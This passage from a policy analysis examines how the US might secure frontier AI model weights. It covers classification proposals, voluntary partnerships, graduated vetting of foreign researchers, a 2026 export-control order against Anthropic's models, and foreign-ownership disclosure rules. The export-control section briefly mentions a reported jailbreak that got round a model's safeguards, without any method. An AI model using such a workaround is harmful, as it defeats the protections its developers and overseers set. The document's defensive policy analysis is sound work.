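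If such a system copied the existing one, classification would require personnel and company clearances. Only cleared people could access the weights, which would have to be kept on approved computers. The restrictions would also apply to the same information in a researcher's notes or a successor model. Arnold's proposal requires a new system because the present one generally does not cover a private company's own inventions.

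Classification would also affect much of a developer's business. A company runs copies of its weights in many data centers to serve customers, and Aschenbrenner accepted that these sites would need the same intense security as training sites. Arnold's tiers would spare most AI companies, but the models most likely to count as high-risk are the most capable ones, which developers have the strongest commercial reasons to deploy widely.

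### The costs that proponents accept

Belfield writes that under the strictest security, researchers used to working in a technology company might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, give up tools such as Slack, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Investigators would ask about their finances, drug use and sex lives. Belfield expects severe effects on recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Harris and Harris would also monitor communications and review personal phones and laptops, and they would prefer new sites far from cities. They reply that many researchers see their work as a calling and would accept these conditions rather than be left behind. That is a guess, and researchers could take jobs at less restricted companies unless the rules covered every frontier developer.

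Aschenbrenner answers the objection that security would slow developers by arguing that the country is better off advancing at 90 percent of full pace and keeping the results than advancing at full pace and losing them all. The comparison assumes that strict security works completely and that weak security protects nothing. A less extreme version is still plausible. A developer slowed by 10 percent achieves in a year what would otherwise have taken about eleven months, so its lead shrinks by a little over a month. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to figures Mahmood cites. On those numbers, strict security helps on balance if it prevents thefts worth more than about a month of progress each year. But the 10 percent is Aschenbrenner's illustration, and nobody has measured how much the full set of restrictions would slow development.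 He also argues that starting early would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later, once the government recognized the danger.

Excluding foreign researchers could do more harm than slowing everyone down. A senior researcher at one developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. Mahmood says that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and argues that Beijing can put pressure on them. Harris and Harris warn of the same pressure, through relatives and assets in China, but they also call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI. They propose aggressively expanding limited access authorizations so that the government could vet and admit foreign talent. The expansion would have to be large, because the contractor program treats these authorizations as a narrow exception.

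Proponents also want the government to share the cost. Arnold describes the spending as a joint investment that would strengthen the leading developers, and Harris and Harris propose that the government pay directly for security that private investors will not fund.

Secrecy also does harm outside the companies. Belfield blames it in part for Cold War scares such as the imagined "missile gap", because few people could check the claims that drove the arms race. He suggests strong protections for whistleblowers and close oversight by Congress and the courts. Arnold has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks transparency alone cannot keep foreign spies out.

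Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect. His list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. If AI researchers underwent the same vetting, a similar breach would give a foreign intelligence service details of their debts, relatives and past mistakes, which it could use to recruit or blackmail them.

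## The case for voluntary partnership and contract conditions

The main alternative to a general legal duty is for the government to help developers that want help, and to set security conditions only for what it buys. The Trump administration took this position in June 2026 in an executive order and a presidential memorandum. Its supporters argue that developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their models, and the money and skill to do it, while badly designed rules could slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. Developers lack some things that only the government has, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them, but an agency can share those without regulating anyone.

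### How existing security regimes work

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines eight sets of American security rules for private organizations, although its text says seven. One is the NISP. The others cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power stations, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and defense contractors' sensitive but unclassified information. The team also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at AI developers at the time, and some officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office.

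The regimes address different problems. The electricity rules exist because one careless utility can bring down a shared grid. The chemical and nuclear rules exist because theft or sabotage would mostly hurt outsiders, which leaves the company with too little reason to pay for prevention. The NISP exists to let the government share its own secrets with companies safely, and does not correct either kind of market failure. The usual argument for compulsory security at frontier developers is that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others. The chemical and nuclear rules are therefore closer precedents for that argument than the NISP is.

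Mitch and colleagues class the NISP as an opt-in regime with prescriptive rules, which specify how a company must protect information as well as what the protection must achieve. One security manager told them this made the rules easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and a cybersecurity expert warned that companies may meet every requirement and assume they are secure. Firms with fewer than 50 employees often report that the requirements keep them out of government work.

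The government can prosecute people who deliberately mishandle classified information, but its main leverage over a company is the power to end the company's facility clearance. This threat works only if the company values classified work. A frontier developer with millions of commercial customers can easily give up its clearance, unlike a shipyard that builds submarines.

Voluntary promises also have a poor record when nobody checks them. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who visited a sample in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The department now requires many contractors to use independent assessors. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had assessed themselves.

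This evidence is about whether organizations follow rules, and a company can comply fully with a weak standard and still lose its secrets. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the covered organizations protect themselves.

### Four models for AI developers

The RAND team used the comparison to design four arrangements for AI developers. Under the strictest, which would need an act of Congress, an agency in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers by the computing power used to train their models. In the team's example, a developer that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to defend against foreign states, report serious breaches within 72 hours, and admit inspectors and government hackers to test its defenses. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million,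 and the agency could suspend training until the developer fixed the problem.

A second model, proposed by RAND, would put the conditions in federal purchasing rules. The White House budget office would require any developer whose models federal agencies use to obtain an authorization from an expanded version of FedRAMP, the cloud-vetting program. An independent assessor would first test the developer's security, and the authorization would have to be renewed about every two years. Agencies can now use a model through an approved cloud service even if the developer has not applied the same controls to the computers on which it builds the model. The new authorization would close this gap by also covering tampering and theft during development.

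The required security would rise with the sensitivity of the work. A model that handles personnel files would need protection up to the third of RAND's five security levels, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need the fifth. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organizations, estimates that a developer needs at least five years and active government support to reach the fifth level. If the Pentagon required that level today, it would have no frontier models for classified work. Mitch and colleagues recognize the general problem that a buyer who wants the best models cannot set terms so strict that their developers refuse the contract.

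The third model is an industry body. Its members would write the standards, hire outside auditors, publish a register of certified models and expel companies that failed to correct their faults. Under the fourth, each developer would set its own standards, and the government would help with particular problems. The table gives the team's ratings.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
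|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These judgments are rough, and a more detailed comparison in the same report rates the burden of industry certification as moderate. The team also thought the industry model could do better than its rating, because developers know which safeguards work in their own systems and may take more care over rules they wrote themselves. The team recommends none of the four models outright. It thinks government-led rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is more moderate. Supporters of the voluntary approach can cite RAND on its low burden, but RAND also ranked it last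 on security.

### Help that only the government can give

The case for the fourth model depends on how useful the government's help is. Interviewees told the RAND team that security information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and came from a confusing number of agencies. One wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find for themselves, and more assessments that executives could use to decide how much to spend on security. Mitch and colleagues propose a single agency as the developers' point of contact. The agency could brief a few cleared employees or pass on "tearlines", short declassified extracts that leave out how the government learned something. Cleared employees can learn more, but they cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues.

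Government hackers could also test developers' defenses. Private testers typically spend two or three months on a client, but a team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months simulating a foreign state's attack on a civilian federal agency. Some government teams can copy methods known only from classified intelligence. Agencies already offer free tests to defense contractors and infrastructure operators. But CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and a developer might not want officials to find weaknesses that could invite closer scrutiny.

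The RAND team describes three kinds of vetting to address insider threats. DCSA could give ordinary clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, even if they had no classified contract. It could then run continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks to monitor people after they are cleared. This approach would exclude everyone who is not a US citizen. Alternatively, DCSA could investigate selected risks, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and let the developer decide whether to employ the person. That option would be open to foreign researchers, but DCSA would need new legal authority.

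The lightest method is a name check, in which the developer submits a list of employees and receives a pass or fail for each. The government does something similar for port workers, and it used to check chemical plant workers against its terrorism watchlist. The chemical program identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links before its legal authority expired in 2023. But a name check can only flag people the government already suspects, and a foreign service recruiting inside an AI company would look for someone with a clean record. Innocent people can also lose their jobs because of outdated watchlist entries. Full investigations find more, but DCSA had a large backlog of them in 2025.

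Gekker and colleagues propose going further by helping developers obtain and run facility clearances. Their project would supply policies, training courses, procedures for processing clearances and a larger pool of experienced facility security officers. They argue that a developer without cleared staff and premises cannot bid for classified contracts or see classified intelligence that might improve its defenses. They also describe threats that ordinary background checks can miss. North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

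More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda through interviews, a workshop and ratings of how hard each idea would be to carry out. Based on their scores, stronger government background checks, the category that includes the clearance project, ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The authors disclose that Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers, could profit from several of the recommendations, but they do not list clearance support among them.

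The project would make a clearance easier to manage without changing what it covers. The developer would still need a sponsor, and its commercial weights would still fall outside DCSA's inspections. Those weights would benefit indirectly, from better intelligence and a security staff used to thinking about espionage. Besides voluntary measures, Gekker and colleagues want the government to share the cost of expensive safeguards and, where necessary, to require them.

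### The order of 2 June and its unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, presents the voluntary approach as a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

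Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and fix their weaknesses before criminals get a similar one. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

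One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but its framework is mainly a way to learn what a model can do. The framework's references to cybersecurity and insider risk concern the government's access to the model, and it does not address how the developer guards its weights. It could also create a new target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems would hold a concentration of sensitive model details and threat data that hackers might want. Companies that join can expect closer cooperation with security agencies and harder questions about their models' design and training data.

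The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, the White House announced that the framework was finished but declined to publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests and thresholds are classified, but officials also would not disclose the contents of the framework itself, which is unclassified, or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. That week, lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

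Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary the arrangement is. A developer that declines might suffer no consequences, or might find officials less friendly the next time it needs their help. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. Liu would keep the framework voluntary but use government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Liu would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, publish the criteria for partners.

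### Offers to developers and terms for suppliers

Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which provides for help with protecting the models themselves. Section 4(c) directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint testing, personnel vetting, research that companies cannot do alone, and the physical and computer security of data centers. They may also include technical support like that given to "Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military.

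A developer could therefore get some of the help that defense contractors receive without taking on a cleared contractor's duties. Section 4(c) does not require it to report its foreign owners, clear its directors or admit inspectors. This makes the offer easy to accept, but an agency has no remedy under the section if the developer ignores its advice. The memorandum does not define "assisting with personnel vetting", which matters for companies that employ many foreign researchers. Agencies had until 3 October 2026 to develop the partnerships. The section does not require them to make the results public, so a developer could be receiving this help without its customers or rivals knowing.

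The memorandum sets stricter terms for companies that sell to national security agencies. Section 3(b) directs officials, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in Section 2. One of those policies requires that no supplier be able to block, degrade or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule also applies to subcontractors, which matters because developers often supply their models through companies such as Palantir. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

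Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts that the memorandum's policies will become requirements in government contracts. Those policies mainly address the issue in the Anthropic dispute, a supplier's power over how the government uses its model. The memorandum also calls for testing of the AI systems that security agencies adopt and for a baseline of security practices at those agencies. It does not require suppliers to protect the commercial copies of their model weights. The administration could add such a condition, since buyers can ask for almost anything, but so far it has used its purchasing power mostly to secure its own freedom of action.

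### Developers that stay out

An opt-in system has the obvious weakness that it doesn't cover developers that decline to join. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing of some models before release. Even a small gap could matter a great deal for theft, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a leading model needs to steal only one. If four of five leading developers have excellent security, the service can target the fifth, and if it succeeds, the country loses most of what the other four spent money to protect.

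The developer least worried about advanced AI may also be the most likely to stay out of a voluntary partnership. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". A company that shared this view would have little reason to accept costly safeguards for the public's sake.

America's electric utilities tried the voluntary approach for decades. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada, the industry formed a body that wrote voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Another huge blackout came in 2003, and the industry body asked Congress for the power to enforce its rules, which it received in 2005. Utilities had the advantage that everyone notices a blackout, whereas an AI developer might never discover that someone had copied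 its weights.

Supporters can reply that the gap is small in practice. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of them want government business. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025, and three of the four reviewed the draft framework. But a developer can give the NSA early access to a model, or sell a copy to the military, without improving the security of its other copies. Wide participation would close the gap only if participants committed to protecting the weights.

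A better reply is that nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with existing government and industry standards, and found that some important ones had no detailed standard, including special hardware to protect weights while a model is running and vetting investors for foreign influence. A law passed now would have to be vague about such measures or risk locking in immature methods. Officials may also lack the expertise to keep the rules current. Developers and NIST could work out the methods together first, and Congress could make them compulsory once they were shown to work, much as it did with the electricity standards.

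That is a good argument for delay on the hardest defenses against foreign states, which may take years of research whatever the law requires. It is much weaker for multifactor authentication, prompt reporting of break-ins and limits on how many employees can copy the weights. Companies already know how to do these things, and the defense contractors who did not use multifactor authentication in 2019 already had standards that called for it.

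## The case for graduated vetting instead of clearances

Ordinary security clearances would shut out much of a frontier developer's research staff, because only US citizens can hold them. Some advocates of tighter security therefore propose graduated vetting, in which the depth of a background check depends on what an employee can access. Someone who designs the chat window would get a brief check, and someone who can copy the model weights would get a thorough one, regardless of citizenship. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) makes this case in detail. It appeared after a government order in June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

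Graduated vetting covers a company's staff but not its owners. Developers could adopt it voluntarily or Congress could require it, so people who disagree about whether it should be mandatory can still support it.

### The citizenship rule and its exception

*Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, explains that Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility for classified information to US citizens. That excludes permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas. The NISPOM rule also requires contractors to "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access.

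The exception is the limited access authorization for non-citizens with rare skills. Harrow Lane, the imaginary scheduling company, could apply for one for its Indian optimization engineer. It would first need either a disclosure official's written decision that the engineer may see the flight plans or an export license approved by the State Department. The Air Force official in charge of the program would have to endorse the application, and Harrow Lane would have to submit an approved technology control plan, its written rules on who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. The engineer would then undergo the investigation used for Top Secret clearances, even though the authorization stops at Secret. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* lists these steps. Under the eCFR text, a non-citizen cannot start work on temporary eligibility while the investigation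 continues, though an American colleague might.

Some information is off limits even to someone with a limited access authorization, including intelligence, nuclear weapons data, and anything officials have not approved for release to that person's country. A developer's security chief who was not a US citizen could not read intelligence reports about who was trying to steal from the company. For a Chinese citizen, the release requirement would presumably rule out nearly everything. If Congress adopted Arnold's proposal to classify high-risk models and officials marked the weights Top Secret, no limited access authorization could cover them. The expansion that Harris and Harris propose would therefore require changing the conditions of these authorizations as well as issuing more of them.

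### How many researchers the rule would affect

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share without citizenship must be lower, because the figure includes naturalized citizens, who can hold clearances. But if half of that group lacked citizenship, a citizens-only rule would still exclude more than a third of leading researchers.

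Figures on Chinese researchers are harder to interpret. Just Security cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which counts authors at NeurIPS and other top AI conferences. By its account, 38 percent of these authors earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Mahmood applied the same 38 percent only to researchers at American institutions, so the number is best treated as approximate. Both sources describe where people studied, which is a poor guide to citizenship. Conference authors also include many academics, and the developers publish no comparable figures for their own staff.

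Researchers whom the United States turns away can work elsewhere, and China is the main alternative. The Chinese government recruits through programs such as Qiming and has pursued leading researchers with no previous ties to China. Excluding researchers could therefore cause some of the leakage it is meant to prevent, because those who leave would take their knowledge of a developer's methods with them.

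### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order requiring a license to send its Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 model to any country, or to release either one to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text Bloomberg (2026) obtained. The order expressly covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign persons inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California as well as its customers abroad.

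Lutnick wrote, without giving details, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Reuters (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It also says the demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither account involved misconduct by an employee.

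Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to NDTV's account of a New York Times report, executives had less than 90 minutes to do so, and nearly a week later many employees still had little idea why the government had acted. Anthropic's older models stayed available, but without a license, a foreign researcher at the company could not use the two newest ones, even to work on the weakness that had worried the government.

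Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then began restoring access. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can learn little from that statement about how to avoid a similar order.

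The legal basis for the order was uncertain, and for staff it depended on the job. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release. Law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three Commerce opinions from 2009 to 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An employee who handles the weights directly, however, probably does receive the technology. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

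Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the proposal out of the 2 June executive order, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. The June settlement does not prevent the government from trying again with another company's model.

### Adapting technology control plans

Aerospace companies, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to employ foreign engineers under deemed-export rules. Just Security recommends such a plan for every frontier developer whose foreign employees might reach controlled information. Under Commerce Department guidance, a plan should cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees can then work normally, while the company either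 gets licenses for the few foreign staff whose jobs involve controlled technology or keeps them away from it.

Export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so they exclude fewer people than clearance rules do. An Indian researcher with a green card can work on export-controlled technology without a license but cannot hold a clearance.

A chipmaker knows which of its files contain controlled designs and can record who opens them, but an AI model can produce controlled information in reply to a question, and people may not realize it will until the answer appears. Just Security therefore argues that developers should log employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers. The logs would deter misuse and help a company work out what it had released. They would also contain any controlled answers, so the company would have to restrict access to them.

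The article's screening proposal draws on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military technology. Section 126.18 lets foreign companies that lawfully receive American arms data share it with certain employees of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. A French citizen secretly paid by a Chinese laboratory should fail such a test but would pass under a rule that only excluded Chinese nationals.

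The test's phrase "continuing contact with nationals" covers anyone who phones a parent in Shanghai. If a developer treated every such contact as disqualifying, it would exclude almost as many Chinese citizens as a nationality ban would, along with many Americans who have relatives in China. The test is an improvement only if reviewers distinguish a weekly call home from paid consulting for a military university.

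Under Just Security's plan, the depth of vetting would depend on the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities would get the contacts review. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get something close to a clearance investigation, with a long questionnaire, continuous vetting and the government's criteria, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

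In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter system of graduated vetting. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants to enable developers to reach the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft, from March 2026, assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to the most important models and systems. All employees complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and references.

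Other duties increase with access. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. This requires far more of ordinary staff than Just Security does, and a developer with thousands of employees would have to process a very large number of questionnaires to monitor the people in a few sensitive jobs.

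Thiergart and colleagues tie the levels to access and set no citizenship requirement, but they have not decided what would count as equivalent screening for non-citizens. A citizenship rule could also come from Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security baseline for classified cloud systems, on which they plan to build the complete standard. *Personnel Screening*, a page on the security controls reference site myctrl.tools, lists a Pentagon requirement that administrators be US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. The Task Force would have to drop or amend that requirement to let a developer employ someone on a work visa as a weights administrator.

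### Three jobs at one developer

A hypothetical AI developer in San Francisco employs a Brazilian product engineer, a French evaluator and an Indian administrator of model weights. All three are on work visas, so none could hold a clearance.

The product engineer builds the company's phone app and uses the same released models as its customers. Under Just Security's approach, the developer checks the engineer's immigration status, searches the government's lists of restricted people and does little else. The SL5 draft would probably put the job in one of its two lowest levels, where employees complete the questionnaire, sign a nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring. Investigating the engineer for a clearance would protect very little, because a spy in this job could learn hardly more about the weights than a paying customer. An order like Lutnick's would still cut the engineer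 off from the model.

The evaluator tests how dangerous an unreleased model would be in the wrong hands by asking it for help with making a nerve agent or breaking into a power company, so the evaluator may see information that nobody outside the company can get from the model. If an answer contains controlled technology, the developer has in effect exported it to France. The developer therefore reviews the evaluator's travel, finances and foreign contacts, and logs each session. Existing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a license. If no exception applies, the developer must apply for a license and keep the evaluator off the controlled work in the meantime.

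A Chinese evaluator who passed every check on contacts and conduct would still face much greater obstacles, because no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person, includes a resume that officials examine for the risk of diversion, and takes time. If the model's answer counts as military data under ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. The developer may not know which rules apply until it has seen the answer. Just Security accepts that developers may have to exclude these employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but would let the employees keep using the models for other work. Nationality would therefore still decide some assignments, and China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

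The weights administrator maintains the servers where the model is stored and could, without other safeguards, copy it. A clearance investigation makes the most sense for this job, and both proposals come close to one. Investigators would ask about the administrator's debts, overseas relatives and loyalties, and under the SL5 draft they would also interview references. Export law is more permissive. Giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, but no entry on the Commerce Department's control list specifically covers weights. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have created one, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The developer could therefore probably give the Indian administrator the job without a license, unless Commerce sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

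Thiergart and colleagues also assume that vetting will sometimes fail. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network, and visitors without the highest sensitivity level need a continuous escort. At least one top-level custodian must help approve any operation on the weights. A physical limit on the outgoing connection is meant to make the weights impractical to copy over the network even if the other defenses fail. These measures work the same way against a disloyal insider of any nationality.

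### What employers cannot find out

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports by outside investigators. If the imaginary developer hires a firm to look into the weights administrator's foreign ties, it may have to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the administrator request a copy of the report. These rules protect people in ordinary jobs from losing work over a false accusation, but when the subject is a spy, they let a foreign intelligence service see what the investigators found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

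Just Security suggests two remedies. The government could keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation, perhaps through the vetting help that NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, offers to willing companies. Alternatively, Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Both would leave an innocent employee with less chance to correct a mistake, so the set of jobs would need to be small. Neither would automatically settle how much employee monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws permit, a related question that the SL5 draft leaves open.

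A company can confirm a degree or find a lawsuit, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign intelligence officers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may require government help against the adversary they have in mind, which is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A later version of their screening rules, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, would let developers either rely on government investigators and their legal powers, which the Task Force thinks would give the strongest assurance, or use the sensitivity levels on their own.

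This is a good reason to involve the government in vetting weights administrators, but it does not follow that they must be citizens. Officials could check a foreign employee against intelligence records without granting a clearance, as in the RAND team's option of having DCSA investigate selected risks. But those records may contain little about someone who grew up abroad. American investigators cannot freely interview former neighbors and employers in Shenzhen, so a clean result means less for a person who lived there until last year than for one who has spent twenty years in Ohio. For the few jobs with direct access to weights, that is a serious argument for preferring people with long records in the United States, whatever their citizenship, since a citizen who has spent twenty years in Shenzhen would be just as hard to check. A developer that reserved those jobs for citizens on its own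 initiative could also break the discrimination law that Belfield describes.

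## Foreign investors and partners under the ownership rules

Frontier developers raise billions of dollars from foreign investors, and some are building data centers overseas with foreign partners. Vetting employees does not limit what an investor can lawfully do, such as ask managers for technical information or help choose who runs the company. The contractor program handles this through a review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which allows foreign investment on conditions.

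### The test for foreign influence

Under section 117.11 of the eCFR, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest, such as an investor, has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, even if it has never used that power. The power must be such that its use could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. The test also covers foreign governments that use this power or could use it later, whether through shares, contracts or influence over board appointments.

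DCSA weighs eight factors together, and the rule sets no ownership percentage at which FOCI begins. The agency looks at the record of espionage against American targets, past penalties for transferring technology without permission, and compliance with American laws and contracts. It also considers how sensitive the information is, how large the foreign holding is at each level of the corporate chain, what security agreements the United States has with the investor's country, and whether a foreign government owns any part of the company. The eighth factor is anything else that would let foreigners control or influence the business. DCSA would therefore treat a 10 percent stake held by a Canadian pension fund very differently from the same stake held by a Chinese state company.

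Whether a foreign government owns an investor matters a great deal for frontier developers, because many of their largest foreign backers are sovereign funds. The first half of the test is less useful against model theft because it covers only access to classified information. An investor who could obtain a developer's commercial weights would not put the company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for that reason alone. The second half also covers harm to a classified contract. If the military relies on a developer's model, an investor with power over how the company trains it could harm the contract without access to any classified information.

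### What a company must disclose

A company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 and must provide supporting documents for every "yes" answer. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) has nine questions. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision, from February 2026. According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article for employers of cleared staff, the new revision has the same number of questions and the same thresholds.

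Calder is an imaginary frontier developer worth $200 billion, with revenue of $10 billion a year. A Gulf state's sovereign fund owns 9 percent and has no board seat. A Japanese technology group owns 15 percent and appoints one of nine directors. A quarter of Calder's revenue comes from abroad, though its largest foreign customer accounts for only 4 percent. It rents a data center in the Gulf from a state-owned company. If an agency sponsored Calder for a facility clearance, Calder would fill out the form roughly as follows.

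| Question | Threshold | Calder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign shareholders | 5% of any class of stock | Yes: 9% and 15% |
| 2. Calder's own stakes in foreign entities | 10% | Yes, if it has a Gulf subsidiary |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | Any | Yes, if the Japanese group's director is not a US citizen |
| 4. Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Any, used or not | Yes: the right to appoint a director |
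| 5. Contracts and arrangements with foreign persons | Any | Yes: the data center, foreign customers and others |
| 6. Debts and obligations to foreign persons | Any | Yes: the rent on the data center |
| 7a. Revenue or income from one foreign person | 5% | No: 4% |
| 7b. Revenue or income from all foreign persons | 15% | Yes: 25% |
| 8. Managers' or directors' roles with foreign persons | Any | Yes, if the director also works for the Japanese group |
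| 9. Any other means of foreign influence | Any | No, unless the other answers leave something out |

The May 2025 revision cut the threshold for combined foreign revenue from 30 percent to 15 percent, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A company that sells subscriptions worldwide will often exceed 15 percent even if it has no foreign owners.

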